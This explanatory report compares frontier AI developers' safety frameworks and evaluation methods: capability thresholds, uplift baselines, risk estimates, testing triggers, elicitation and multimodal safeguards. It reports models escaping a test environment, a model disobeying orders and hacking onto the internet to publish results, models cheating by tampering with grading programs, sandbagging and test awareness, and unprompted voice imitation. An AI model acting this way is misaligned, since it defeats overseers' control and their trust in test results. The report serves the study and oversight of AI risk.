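- **Tier 3:** it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

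Each tier combines skill with the ability to deceive, and the framework doesn't explain how to classify a model that has only one of these. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL concerns whether a model can discover and use relevant details of its situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control without further protections. The *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review calls this definition vague and says it isn't clear which tests would show whether a model has reached the level. It also considers this the most important TCL to get right.

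Anthropic's threshold depends on both a model's abilities and how people use it. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting alone and covertly. It must also be plausible that such a system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one. For example, a model that only drafts emails might pose little risk until someone lets it edit the code that trains its successor.

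### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company argues that monitoring and other measures around a released model may address the risk better than tests before release. Google has a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions, and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale.

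OpenAI's argument makes sense for a political influence campaign, where the bottleneck may be reaching people. That requires accounts, money and an audience, and a test of the model's persuasiveness won't measure any of those. The argument is much weaker for a personalised assistant that already talks to millions of people every day and knows what worries them. For such a product, a developer may need to test how persuasive the model becomes over months of conversation. Google's phrase "over the course of interactions" at least allows for such a test.

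### What counts as help

Many of these thresholds depend on uplift, or how much a model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task. Uplift is measured against a baseline. Google uses a world without generative AI, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses the AI models available in 2023.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. In a hypothetical study, 10 out of 100 beginners might complete a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 15 with the best model of 2023, 27 with last year's model and 30 with the new one.

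- Against the tools of 2021, the new model triples the success rate and adds 20 percentage points.
- Against the 2023 model, it doubles the rate and adds 15 points.
- Against last year's model, it adds only 3 points.

All three comparisons are correct. The first is the best measure of how much AI has changed the risk overall. The last leaves out most of that change, but it is useful for judging how much risk one new release adds, provided the older model remains available.

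A baseline that excludes generative AI also differs from one fixed at a particular year. If a cheap new laboratory device had made the task easier since 2021, OpenAI's comparison group wouldn't have it, but Google's might, because Google excludes generative AI without specifying a year for everything else. The same model would then appear to give less help under Google's baseline, even though the world had become more dangerous.

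### Safety margins and alert thresholds

Google needs to set its alert threshold far enough below a CCL that models won't reach the CCL between assessments. Suppose a CCL corresponds to 80% on some test, scores rise by five points a month, and Google runs the assessment every three months. Scores would rise 15 points between assessments, so the alert threshold has to be 65% or lower. If scores rise twice as fast, models close that gap in six weeks, and Google has to test more often or lower the alert threshold, both of which its framework allows.

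Google can also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model turns out to be far from the CCL. This is sensible when the test was too easy, but readers of Google's results need to know whether the threshold has moved and why.

The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* distinguishes a TCL, which marks a level of ability that matters in its own right, from an alert threshold, which indicates that a model may be approaching a CCL.

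OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. A low score can help to rule this out, but a high score doesn't prove it, so OpenAI may then use slower methods such as expert testing and laboratory studies. When doubt remains, OpenAI sometimes treats the model as having reached the level, as it did with Astra in August 2026. Some models will therefore get safeguards they don't need, but this seems better than releasing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

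Nobody knows exactly how large these margins should be. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer, but replaced it in October 2024 with informal estimates of how much models would improve. It explained that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure.

### Estimating the risk itself

Even a well-chosen capability threshold leaves out how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would try, and how much damage they would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate these for nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and attacks on infrastructure. They use four factors:

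Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

Here is how the calculation might look for ransomware gangs, with invented figures.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 3% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$60 million** | **$259 million** |

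The total rises more than fourfold even though no single factor more than doubles. A developer that looked only at the success rate would miss over half of the increase.

The errors multiply too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true value of each factor lies between half and double the estimate made with AI. If the errors are independent and evenly spread, the 90% range for the total runs from about $65 million to just over $1 billion. If the estimators overestimate every factor or underestimate every factor, the range widens to between $16 million and $4.1 billion. In that case, the evidence wouldn't show for certain that AI had increased the damage.

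Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, using past attacks, intelligence on attackers and expert review. They then estimated how each factor in that risk would change if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking and security problems. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. The researchers also used language models to play the part of experts and produce estimates on a larger scale. They combined the estimates with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and shows how the totals vary.

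The results suggested that the best AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine cases. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. This is some evidence against judging cyber risk by one ability or one type of attacker.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their estimates of the increase diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the method's results were least certain for the most capable models. The language models predicted less total risk than the human experts and gave more confident estimates, but that is no reason to think they were more accurate. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

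Their method also depends on benchmarks that can still distinguish between models. Once a model solves every task in a benchmark, a later model can't score higher, even if it is much more dangerous.

### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds

A numerical risk threshold would set a maximum probability for a given amount of harm. In the ransomware example, if the errors are independent, there is roughly a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year. A regulator that allowed only a 1% chance would require stronger safeguards, and the developer could estimate how much each safeguard reduced the probability.

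Aviation already uses numerical risk thresholds. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. They argue that numbers let people compare AI with other dangers and see exactly where experts disagree. A numerical prediction is also much easier to check than a prediction of a "significant" increase in damage. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and no increase follows, the modellers know they have something to correct.

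Developers can't use capability thresholds to judge whether their safeguards are sufficient, because the thresholds don't measure the risk that the safeguards are supposed to reduce. They can also miss combinations of abilities. A model's skill at finding flaws and its ability to work alone for a day may each be tolerable, but the two together could be much more dangerous.

The main advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can test for them before release without predicting how many criminals will use the model. Aviation regulators can learn from a long record of flights and failures, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes. A developer under pressure to release a model could choose convenient assumptions about attackers and produce a precise, reassuring risk estimate. Murray and colleagues accept that data on harm from AI are scarce. They also don't claim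 that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, so it would be a poor fit for emotional reliance on a chatbot.

For now, capability thresholds seem better for deciding when a developer must act, and risk estimates for deciding how much protection is enough. Google's misuse CCLs already involve some of both, because judging "additional expected harm" requires at least a rough estimate of likelihood and damage. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others to express such estimates as bands, each covering a wide range of probabilities or harms. Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to try to estimate the harm in dollars, but for a biological attack that has never happened, the evidence may support only a broad band.

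## Deciding when to test and measuring what a model can do

A capability threshold only helps if the developer tests models against it in time. Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so developers don't run all of them on every model version. Each developer has rules for which changes require a full assessment.

### What triggers a full assessment

Google runs a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model externally. Later versions get a less intensive check, called the material capability change assessment. Google runs this check on various saved versions at the end of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Staff consider where the version came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter forms of the tests for specific threats.

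A version may need a full assessment if it meets two conditions:

1. It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

Suppose Google accepted a model because it was poor at finding security flaws. A later version that improves only at writing poems meets at most the first condition. A version that is much better at debugging large programs probably meets both, because debugging and finding security flaws take similar skills.

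Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements can't go unnoticed. If ten updates each add two points to a benchmark score, the tenth is 20 points ahead of the assessed version, even though no single update looked important. But the second condition leaves much to Google's judgement, and Google can skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers.

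OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards deals with the risk. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, significant changes in how people can use an existing model, and small updates that prove unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework, decides unclear cases.

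Anthropic relies more on a fixed schedule. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released by a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The reports must include evaluation results for each model, so these publishing rules also lead to testing.

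On a fixed schedule, a model is reassessed even if nobody notices that it has changed, but the reassessment can come late. If Anthropic released a modest update the day after one report's cut-off date, the next report might not appear for about seven months.

### Models that only the developer uses

A rule that ties testing to public release can trigger it too late. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI reported in July 2026. In the first, the Hugging Face breach, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment. In the second, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Customers had no access to any of these versions. Steven Adler,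 a former OpenAI researcher, compares the first incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

Google requires a full assessment only before external release, although it says it assesses risk throughout development as appropriate. It also reviews "high-risk internal deployments" of models that have reached its thresholds for automated research or misalignment, but it must already have tested a model to know that it has reached one of these thresholds.

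OpenAI's framework explicitly covers important agents (AI systems that act over many steps) used only inside the company, if they represent a substantial advance. OpenAI now requires a safety review before staff start using a model.

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed. Staff may have used the model for some time before that determination. The rule does not cover biological and chemical weapons, even though an employee might misuse an internal model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic may act earlier than the rule requires. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how it reviews models before deploying them internally.

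A company's voluntary practices can differ from what the law can require of it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the separate framework the company wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the documents that regulators can enforce don't cover that stage, which is when the July incidents happened.

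Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a stricter legal rule. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they start training a new frontier model or use it internally. Before training there is no model to test, so the first assessment would have to rely on forecasts and checks of the company's own security. Assessing risks this early still seems worthwhile, since the Hugging Face breach began during a test.

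### New features on an unchanged model

Developers often add features without changing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The three frameworks don't mention memory or voice features by name, so whether adding one would trigger a test depends on the frameworks' general wording.

A **new tool** is the change most likely to trigger a test. If a chatbot gains the ability to run programs on a network, it may be able to carry out attacks it could previously only describe. OpenAI's framework covers "significant new features" that make its earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Google runs its cheaper check after a training run, so adding a tool without further training wouldn't trigger it. However, Google's testers try to anticipate the tools and software people will build around a model, so the last assessment may already cover an ordinary tool.

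Whether adding **memory** calls for new tests depends on the product. An agent that keeps notes between sessions might be able to continue a cyberattack for several days, which would be a good reason for OpenAI to repeat its cyber tests. In a companion chatbot, memory mainly affects emotional reliance and manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for these, so adding memory wouldn't trigger a test under it, however much it changed the product.

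The effect of adding **voice** depends largely on how the developer builds it. If separate software turns speech into text and reads the answers aloud, the model receives much the same input as before. If the developer retrains the model to hear and speak directly, Google's check would account for the new modality. Either kind may still need new safeguard tests.

Anthropic carries out a separate analysis when it releases a more capable model, so it would probably not assess a new feature until the next Risk Report. OpenAI's wording covers features best, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide that a feature is significant. A sensible rule would be to test again whenever a feature gives a model new information about people, new actions it can take, or more time to work alone. This would cover all three examples above, except the simplest kind of voice mode.

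### Four methods of testing

Developers usually start with the cheapest tests and use the costlier ones where doubt remains.

| Method | What it measures | What it can help to rule out | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Performance on fixed questions or tasks that a computer can mark | Abilities far beyond the model, if testers have tried hard to bring them out | That someone could use the ability to cause harm |
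| Expert red-teaming | The most dangerous help that specialists can get in the time available | That specialists can easily get such help | How often the model gives it, or whether a beginner could use it |
| Long agent tasks | How far the model gets alone through many connected steps | Reliable success at similar tasks, given enough runs | Success in a real setting with people who respond |
| Controlled uplift trials | How much better people do with the model than without it | Large improvements, if the trial is big enough | The effect of a newer model or on a more determined group |

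OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. For biological weapons, these include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures and checks on whether a model can use tools, for example to order ingredients online. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that a model is below a threshold or has crossed one, or ask for slower, more detailed studies.

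OpenAI wants these tests to have high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. Suppose four out of twenty models are dangerous and a test flags eight, including all four. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. Recall matters more for a first test, because a false alarm only means the developer has to run another study.

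In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model and judge whether it would work. A virologist may notice that impressive-looking instructions would fail at the second step, or that a casual remark solves a problem that stops most beginners. An automated marking system could easily miss both. But specialists know what to ask, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner would get from the same model.

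### Long agent tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network on which a model must complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. This test is much closer to a real attack than separate hacking puzzles are. A model that is good at most of the steps can still fail if it loses a password it found an hour earlier.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result was strong evidence that the model could take over a weakly defended network, but it didn't show whether the model would succeed against an active security team.

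METR uses a different measure, the time horizon. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would complete half of the tasks. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and fewer of the longer ones.

In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to over 270 hours if it counted as success. A model cheats if it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the program that marks its work.

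How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, which puts its horizon below 20 hours, and 80% if they count cheating as success, which puts its horizon well above 20 hours. If the suite has few longer tasks, testers have little evidence of how far above.

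METR didn't consider its figures for the model robust. The lower figure seems more useful for judging how much the model can do without cheating. But cyberattacks require skill at getting round rules, so a tester who ignored the cheating might miss what makes the model dangerous. The cheating is also evidence about the model's propensities, however METR scores it.

### How many runs are enough

Long tasks are expensive, so testers may run each one only a few times. Suppose a model fails a task in all of 10 independent runs. If its true chance of success on each run is *p*, the chance of 10 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

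(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a success rate as high as about 26%. Testers would need about 100 runs without a success to lower this limit to 3%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

An attacker may also make many more attempts than the testers. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 10 test runs in a row. An attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

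Small samples also make success rates uncertain. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A single genuine success still shows that the model can finish the attack, although a few failures wouldn't be enough to rule that out.

### Controlled uplift trials

An uplift trial tests people instead of the model alone. Researchers give randomly chosen participants access to AI and compare their results with those of participants without it. Because the choice is random, differences in skill or motivation should roughly even out between the groups in a large enough trial.

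Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from genetic material. One group had AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. About half the participants were in each group, so these percentages represent roughly four and five people.

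It is hard to conclude much from such small numbers, so the researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks. They estimated that participants with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI might therefore have more than doubled people's chances of success, or reduced them by about a quarter.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models. If AI had made beginners five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the result would probably have looked very different. But the trial can't rule out a doubling of their chances, which many people would consider the kind of "meaningful" help described in OpenAI's High threshold.

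A larger trial could give a clearer answer. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level.

The trial's timing is a harder problem than its size. Participants used models from mid-2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, when better models were already available. The trial also measured how much help beginners managed to get from the AI, which may be less than it could have given, for instance by using photographs of their failed experiments.

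Even so, trials like this are the best check on the assumption that a model with a high benchmark score will help people in practice. Models already did well on biology benchmarks before this trial, yet the trial found no clear increase in the number of people who completed the work.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, but it may also fail because it refused the request, ran out of time or had poor tools. OpenAI tries to match what a capable attacker could get from the model in several ways:

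- **Settings:** testers use the most capable settings available.
- **Refusals:** they use a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, which may mean training a separate one.
- **Scaffolds:** they use the best available software for giving the model tools, storing its notes and letting it correct mistakes.
- **Further training:** they may train the model on the task if OpenAI plans to release its weights, because attackers could then do the same.

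Letting a model work for longer can greatly improve its performance. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI researchers increased the amount of text that models could process during an attack from 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker would need more money to do this, but little extra skill.

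Repeated attempts also make a model more likely to succeed. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Repetition is most useful when the attacker can quickly tell which attempt worked. A hacker can run ten versions of an attack program in a few minutes, while someone growing a virus might wait days to learn that one attempt had failed.

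Some of Anthropic's evaluations before October 2024 didn't use basic techniques such as choosing the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and it began to track such gaps.

The same log shows that frequent testing and good elicitation can conflict. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval was reasonable when models improved slowly, but six months is a long time if they improve quickly.

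Testers can often find signs of weak elicitation in the transcripts, such as refusals, broken tools and runs that stopped at the time limit. They can also give the model more time or better software and see whether its score rises. If the score is still rising when the testing budget runs out, it reflects the size of the budget as much as the model's ability.

Good elicitation can make a test more dangerous. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running without their usual guardrails so that the test would measure their abilities realistically. Developers therefore need stronger containment for these tests than for ordinary use.

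### Saturated and contaminated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer almost everything correctly, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Developers also can't use it to show that a model is below a capability threshold, because that argument requires the model to fail some of the test. Saturation is usually easy to spot, but writing a harder test can take months.

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model's score then partly measures memory. Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions of similar difficulty. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 60% on the new ones, its training data probably included some of the published questions or very similar ones. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping test items private, but models can undermine this, as happened with the model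 that posted its benchmark results online.

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. This benefits a company advertising its model, but in a risk assessment it is more likely to cause a false alarm, which is better than missing a danger. It can still hide a danger when assessors compare models. If an old model memorised the answers and a new one worked them out, the two could get the same score despite having very different abilities.

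### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave well because it expects someone to check, which would mislead testers about its propensities. It might also deliberately do badly, known as sandbagging, which would mislead them about its capabilities.

Testers may find signs of this in a model's written reasoning, such as a comment that a company's network looks artificial. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a model to check for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objects that such checks depend on a model revealing its intentions in reasoning that people can read. He describes Anthropic as thinking that a model that sandbagged might not always mention it, but would probably do so at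 least sometimes.

Anthropic's argument is plausible for a model that writes out most of its reasoning, but the sample can't prove it. Finding no visible sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts would suggest that the rate of visible sandbagging is below about 0.3%, but it would put no limit on the rate of sandbagging that the model never wrote about.

Testers can look for hidden ability without relying on what the model writes. They can make tasks more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also train it briefly on a few correct answers. If its score then jumps by much more than so little training should produce, it probably had the ability already.

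When a model sandbags, OpenAI's framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried. The second option is simple but requires guessing how much ability the model is hiding. Anthropic acknowledges in its August *Risk Report* that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

### When developers can't rule out a threshold

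OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound because a model's usable abilities can grow after the test. Suppose a model scores 40% in March on a test where 50% corresponds to a threshold. In September, someone releases better software for running it as an agent, and the model crosses the threshold with a score of 55%, even though its weights haven't changed. OpenAI therefore tracks new elicitation techniques and says it will reassess its evaluations as needed.

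The lower bound holds only for genuine successes, because a model that cheated or had memorised the answers may score above its real ability. Testers have to check high scores for cheating and contamination, and low scores for weak elicitation and sandbagging.

These problems make it hard to prove that a capable model is below a threshold. A high score on an automated test doesn't prove that the model is above the threshold either, so a developer has to decide which to assume by default. OpenAI has sometimes made the more cautious assumption, that the model is above it.

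In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In doing so, it did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

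Thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down. One of his examples was a test of whether the model could choose the best moments for harmful actions. Anthropic had not elicited the model's full ability on this test, which weakened its confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. Thezvi would assume that future models have this ability, because a model that wanted to deceive its testers would have a reason to fail.

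That is a sensible precaution when a mistake could be catastrophic and the developer has independent reasons to doubt the test. If the developer applied it to every failed test, testing for that ability would be pointless, because success and failure would lead to the same conclusion. The developer would then have to treat every new model as dangerous and base its case for release entirely on safeguards.

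## Testing models that handle images, sound and video

A model that accepts photographs and speech can fail in ways that typed questions don't reveal. For each new modality (a kind of data, such as images or sound), a tester has three questions to answer:

1. Does it make a risk that the developer already tracks worse?
2. Does it weaken safeguards built for text?
3. Does it create a harm that text could not?

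A good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others. A voice assistant might have no useful information about weapons and refuse every harmful request, yet still be able to imitate a stranger's voice.

### Tracked risks: biology and persuasion

Images matter in biology because much laboratory work depends on recognising problems by sight. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. It has 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include a picture, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, produced the test with the Center for AI Safety and 57 expert virologists. When the test appeared, several models already outperformed most of the experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

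In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Among the models SecureBio had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored all the virologists. The comparison with virologists is rough because experts often answer only some of the questions. GPT-6 Astra later scored 57.8%, the highest result SecureBio had seen, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That figure excludes questions Astra refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused none, so the same exclusion would not change its score.

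A developer can also run the test without the questions that need images, but that changes what it measures. The results in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cover only 107 of the set's 279 questions (38%), because the other 172 need images. A model that gets half of those 107 right would score 50% on the whole set if it did equally well on the image questions, but only 19% if it got them all wrong. A developer that adds image input to a text model therefore can't reuse the old score.

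None of these scores measures how much the picture itself contributes. To measure that, a tester could give a model the same problem three times, once with a photograph, once with an expert's written description of it, and once with a beginner's. If the scores were 50%, 50% and 30%, the photograph would add nothing for an expert but 20 points for a beginner. A trial with people, like the one by Hong and colleagues, could test whether beginners also do better with photographs in a real laboratory.

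Image generators could reveal dangerous information through their output, since a picture can contain written instructions. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), testers took biology and cyber questions from existing tests and told two image models to draw an image containing their reasoning and a final answer. They marked only the answer. Neither model reached the High threshold in either area, but OpenAI still applied biological safeguards suited to a High model. It saw no evidence of a meaningful self-improvement risk, because image models can't write and run code in the way self-improvement would require.

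Sound might matter more for persuasion. OpenAI still tracked persuasion as a risk when it released GPT-4o, a model trained on text, images and sound together. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a study of more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. Recorded clips in the AI's voice shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the AI's measured effects were below 1% in size.

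OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as just inside medium risk. These ratings don't show that speech is less persuasive than writing, because the text study measured opinions on political topics, the voice study measured party preferences, and the two used different human comparisons. A fair test would randomly assign participants to hear or read the same arguments. OpenAI's results also come from a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would be.

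### Safeguards built for text

OpenAI compared typed and spoken requests more directly. It converted its existing safety tests into speech with a voice generator, played them to GPT-4o, and scored a transcript of each reply. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of typed cases and 93% of spoken ones, and the rate of needless refusals hardly changed. OpenAI called this strong transfer from text to audio, which is fair, although the failure rate rose from 5% to 7%.

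The test speech was probably cleaner than much real speech. OpenAI tried 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in how the model applied its safety rules. But it had anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards. Testers can measure this effect by adding noise to the same requests. They also need to listen to some of the replies, because a transcript doesn't show a threatening tone or whose voice the model used.

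A model may refuse a task in one test but not refuse much the same task in another. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that the model refused most tasks about identifying or comparing speakers. Two of the study's tests involved judging whether two clips had the same speaker, and the model refused only one of them. A tester who had used just one of these tests would have misjudged how firm the safeguard was.

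OpenAI tests how its models respond to forbidden requests that combine pictures with text. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and an apparent decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. This comparison measures progress from one model to the next, but it doesn't show whether using a picture can get a model to answer a request it would refuse in text alone.

Some requests are harmful only when words and a picture are combined. "Where does she live?" is an ordinary question about a character in a novel, but not about a stranger in a photograph. A safeguard that checks the sentence and the photograph separately might pass both. The safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5 include a combined check of the picture and the prompt. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's system card for the previous version, does not list this check.

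Whatever the modality, the most informative comparison uses the same requests in both forms. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50 of 1,000 typed requests and 70 of 1,000 spoken ones. If the two sets contained different requests, the gap would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level. If they contained the same requests, testers could look at the disagreements:

- 40 requests got an unsafe answer both ways;
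- 10 got one only when typed;
- 30 got one only when spoken.

If speech made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The 30 requests that worked only in speech are the ones to study first, because they show where the text safeguards fail.

### Voices, faces and places

Between March and June 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to GPT-4o to look for harms specific to speech. The testers spoke 45 languages between them and worked in four phases.

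| Phase | Testers | Input | Output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Text, sound | Text, sound | One exchange |
| 2 | 30 | Text, sound, images | Text, sound | One exchange or several |
| 3 | 65 | Text, sound, images | Text, sound, images | Several exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Sound, video | Sound | Several exchanges in real time, in the phone app |

Adding modalities gradually makes failures easier to trace. If a problem first appears in phase 2, image input is a likely cause, although the model and its safeguards also changed between phases. The last phase matters because the finished app can behave differently from an internal testing tool. The testers' attempts included impersonation, fraud and identifying people and places, and OpenAI turned some of their findings into repeatable tests.

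In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o **imitated the user's voice** without being asked. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices recorded with actors, and added a classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice and stops the output if they don't match. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests, which included clips where the model had copied a voice from the prompt. In English, 4% of its alarms were false (96% precision).

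That precision may not hold in real use, because it depends on how common imitation was among the test clips. If half the clips were normal, the classifier raised false alarms on about 4% of those. If only one real conversation in 10,000 contained an imitation, the same classifier would wrongly cut off about 42,000 conversations in a million while catching 100 imitations. Testers should report the false-alarm rate on normal speech as well as the precision.

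Tests for **identifying people** need to measure both how often a model refuses requests it should refuse and how often it answers requests it is allowed to answer, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure. GPT-4o refused 98% of the voice identification requests it should have refused, up from 83% in an early version. It correctly answered 83% of the permitted requests, up from 70%. Permitted requests include naming the source of a famous quotation, which doesn't depend on recognising the voice.

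When a model **identifies places** from photographs, the risk depends partly on how exact its answer is. Naming the city where a stranger took a selfie rarely helps a stalker, but naming the street might. A test that marked both answers as "correct" would miss that difference.

### Image and video system cards

Sora 2 is a video and audio generator that OpenAI released in 2025. For the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), testers gathered thousands of prompts meant to produce forbidden videos. They ran the prompts through a version of the model trained to comply, then checked whether the product's filters caught the results.

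| Type of content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

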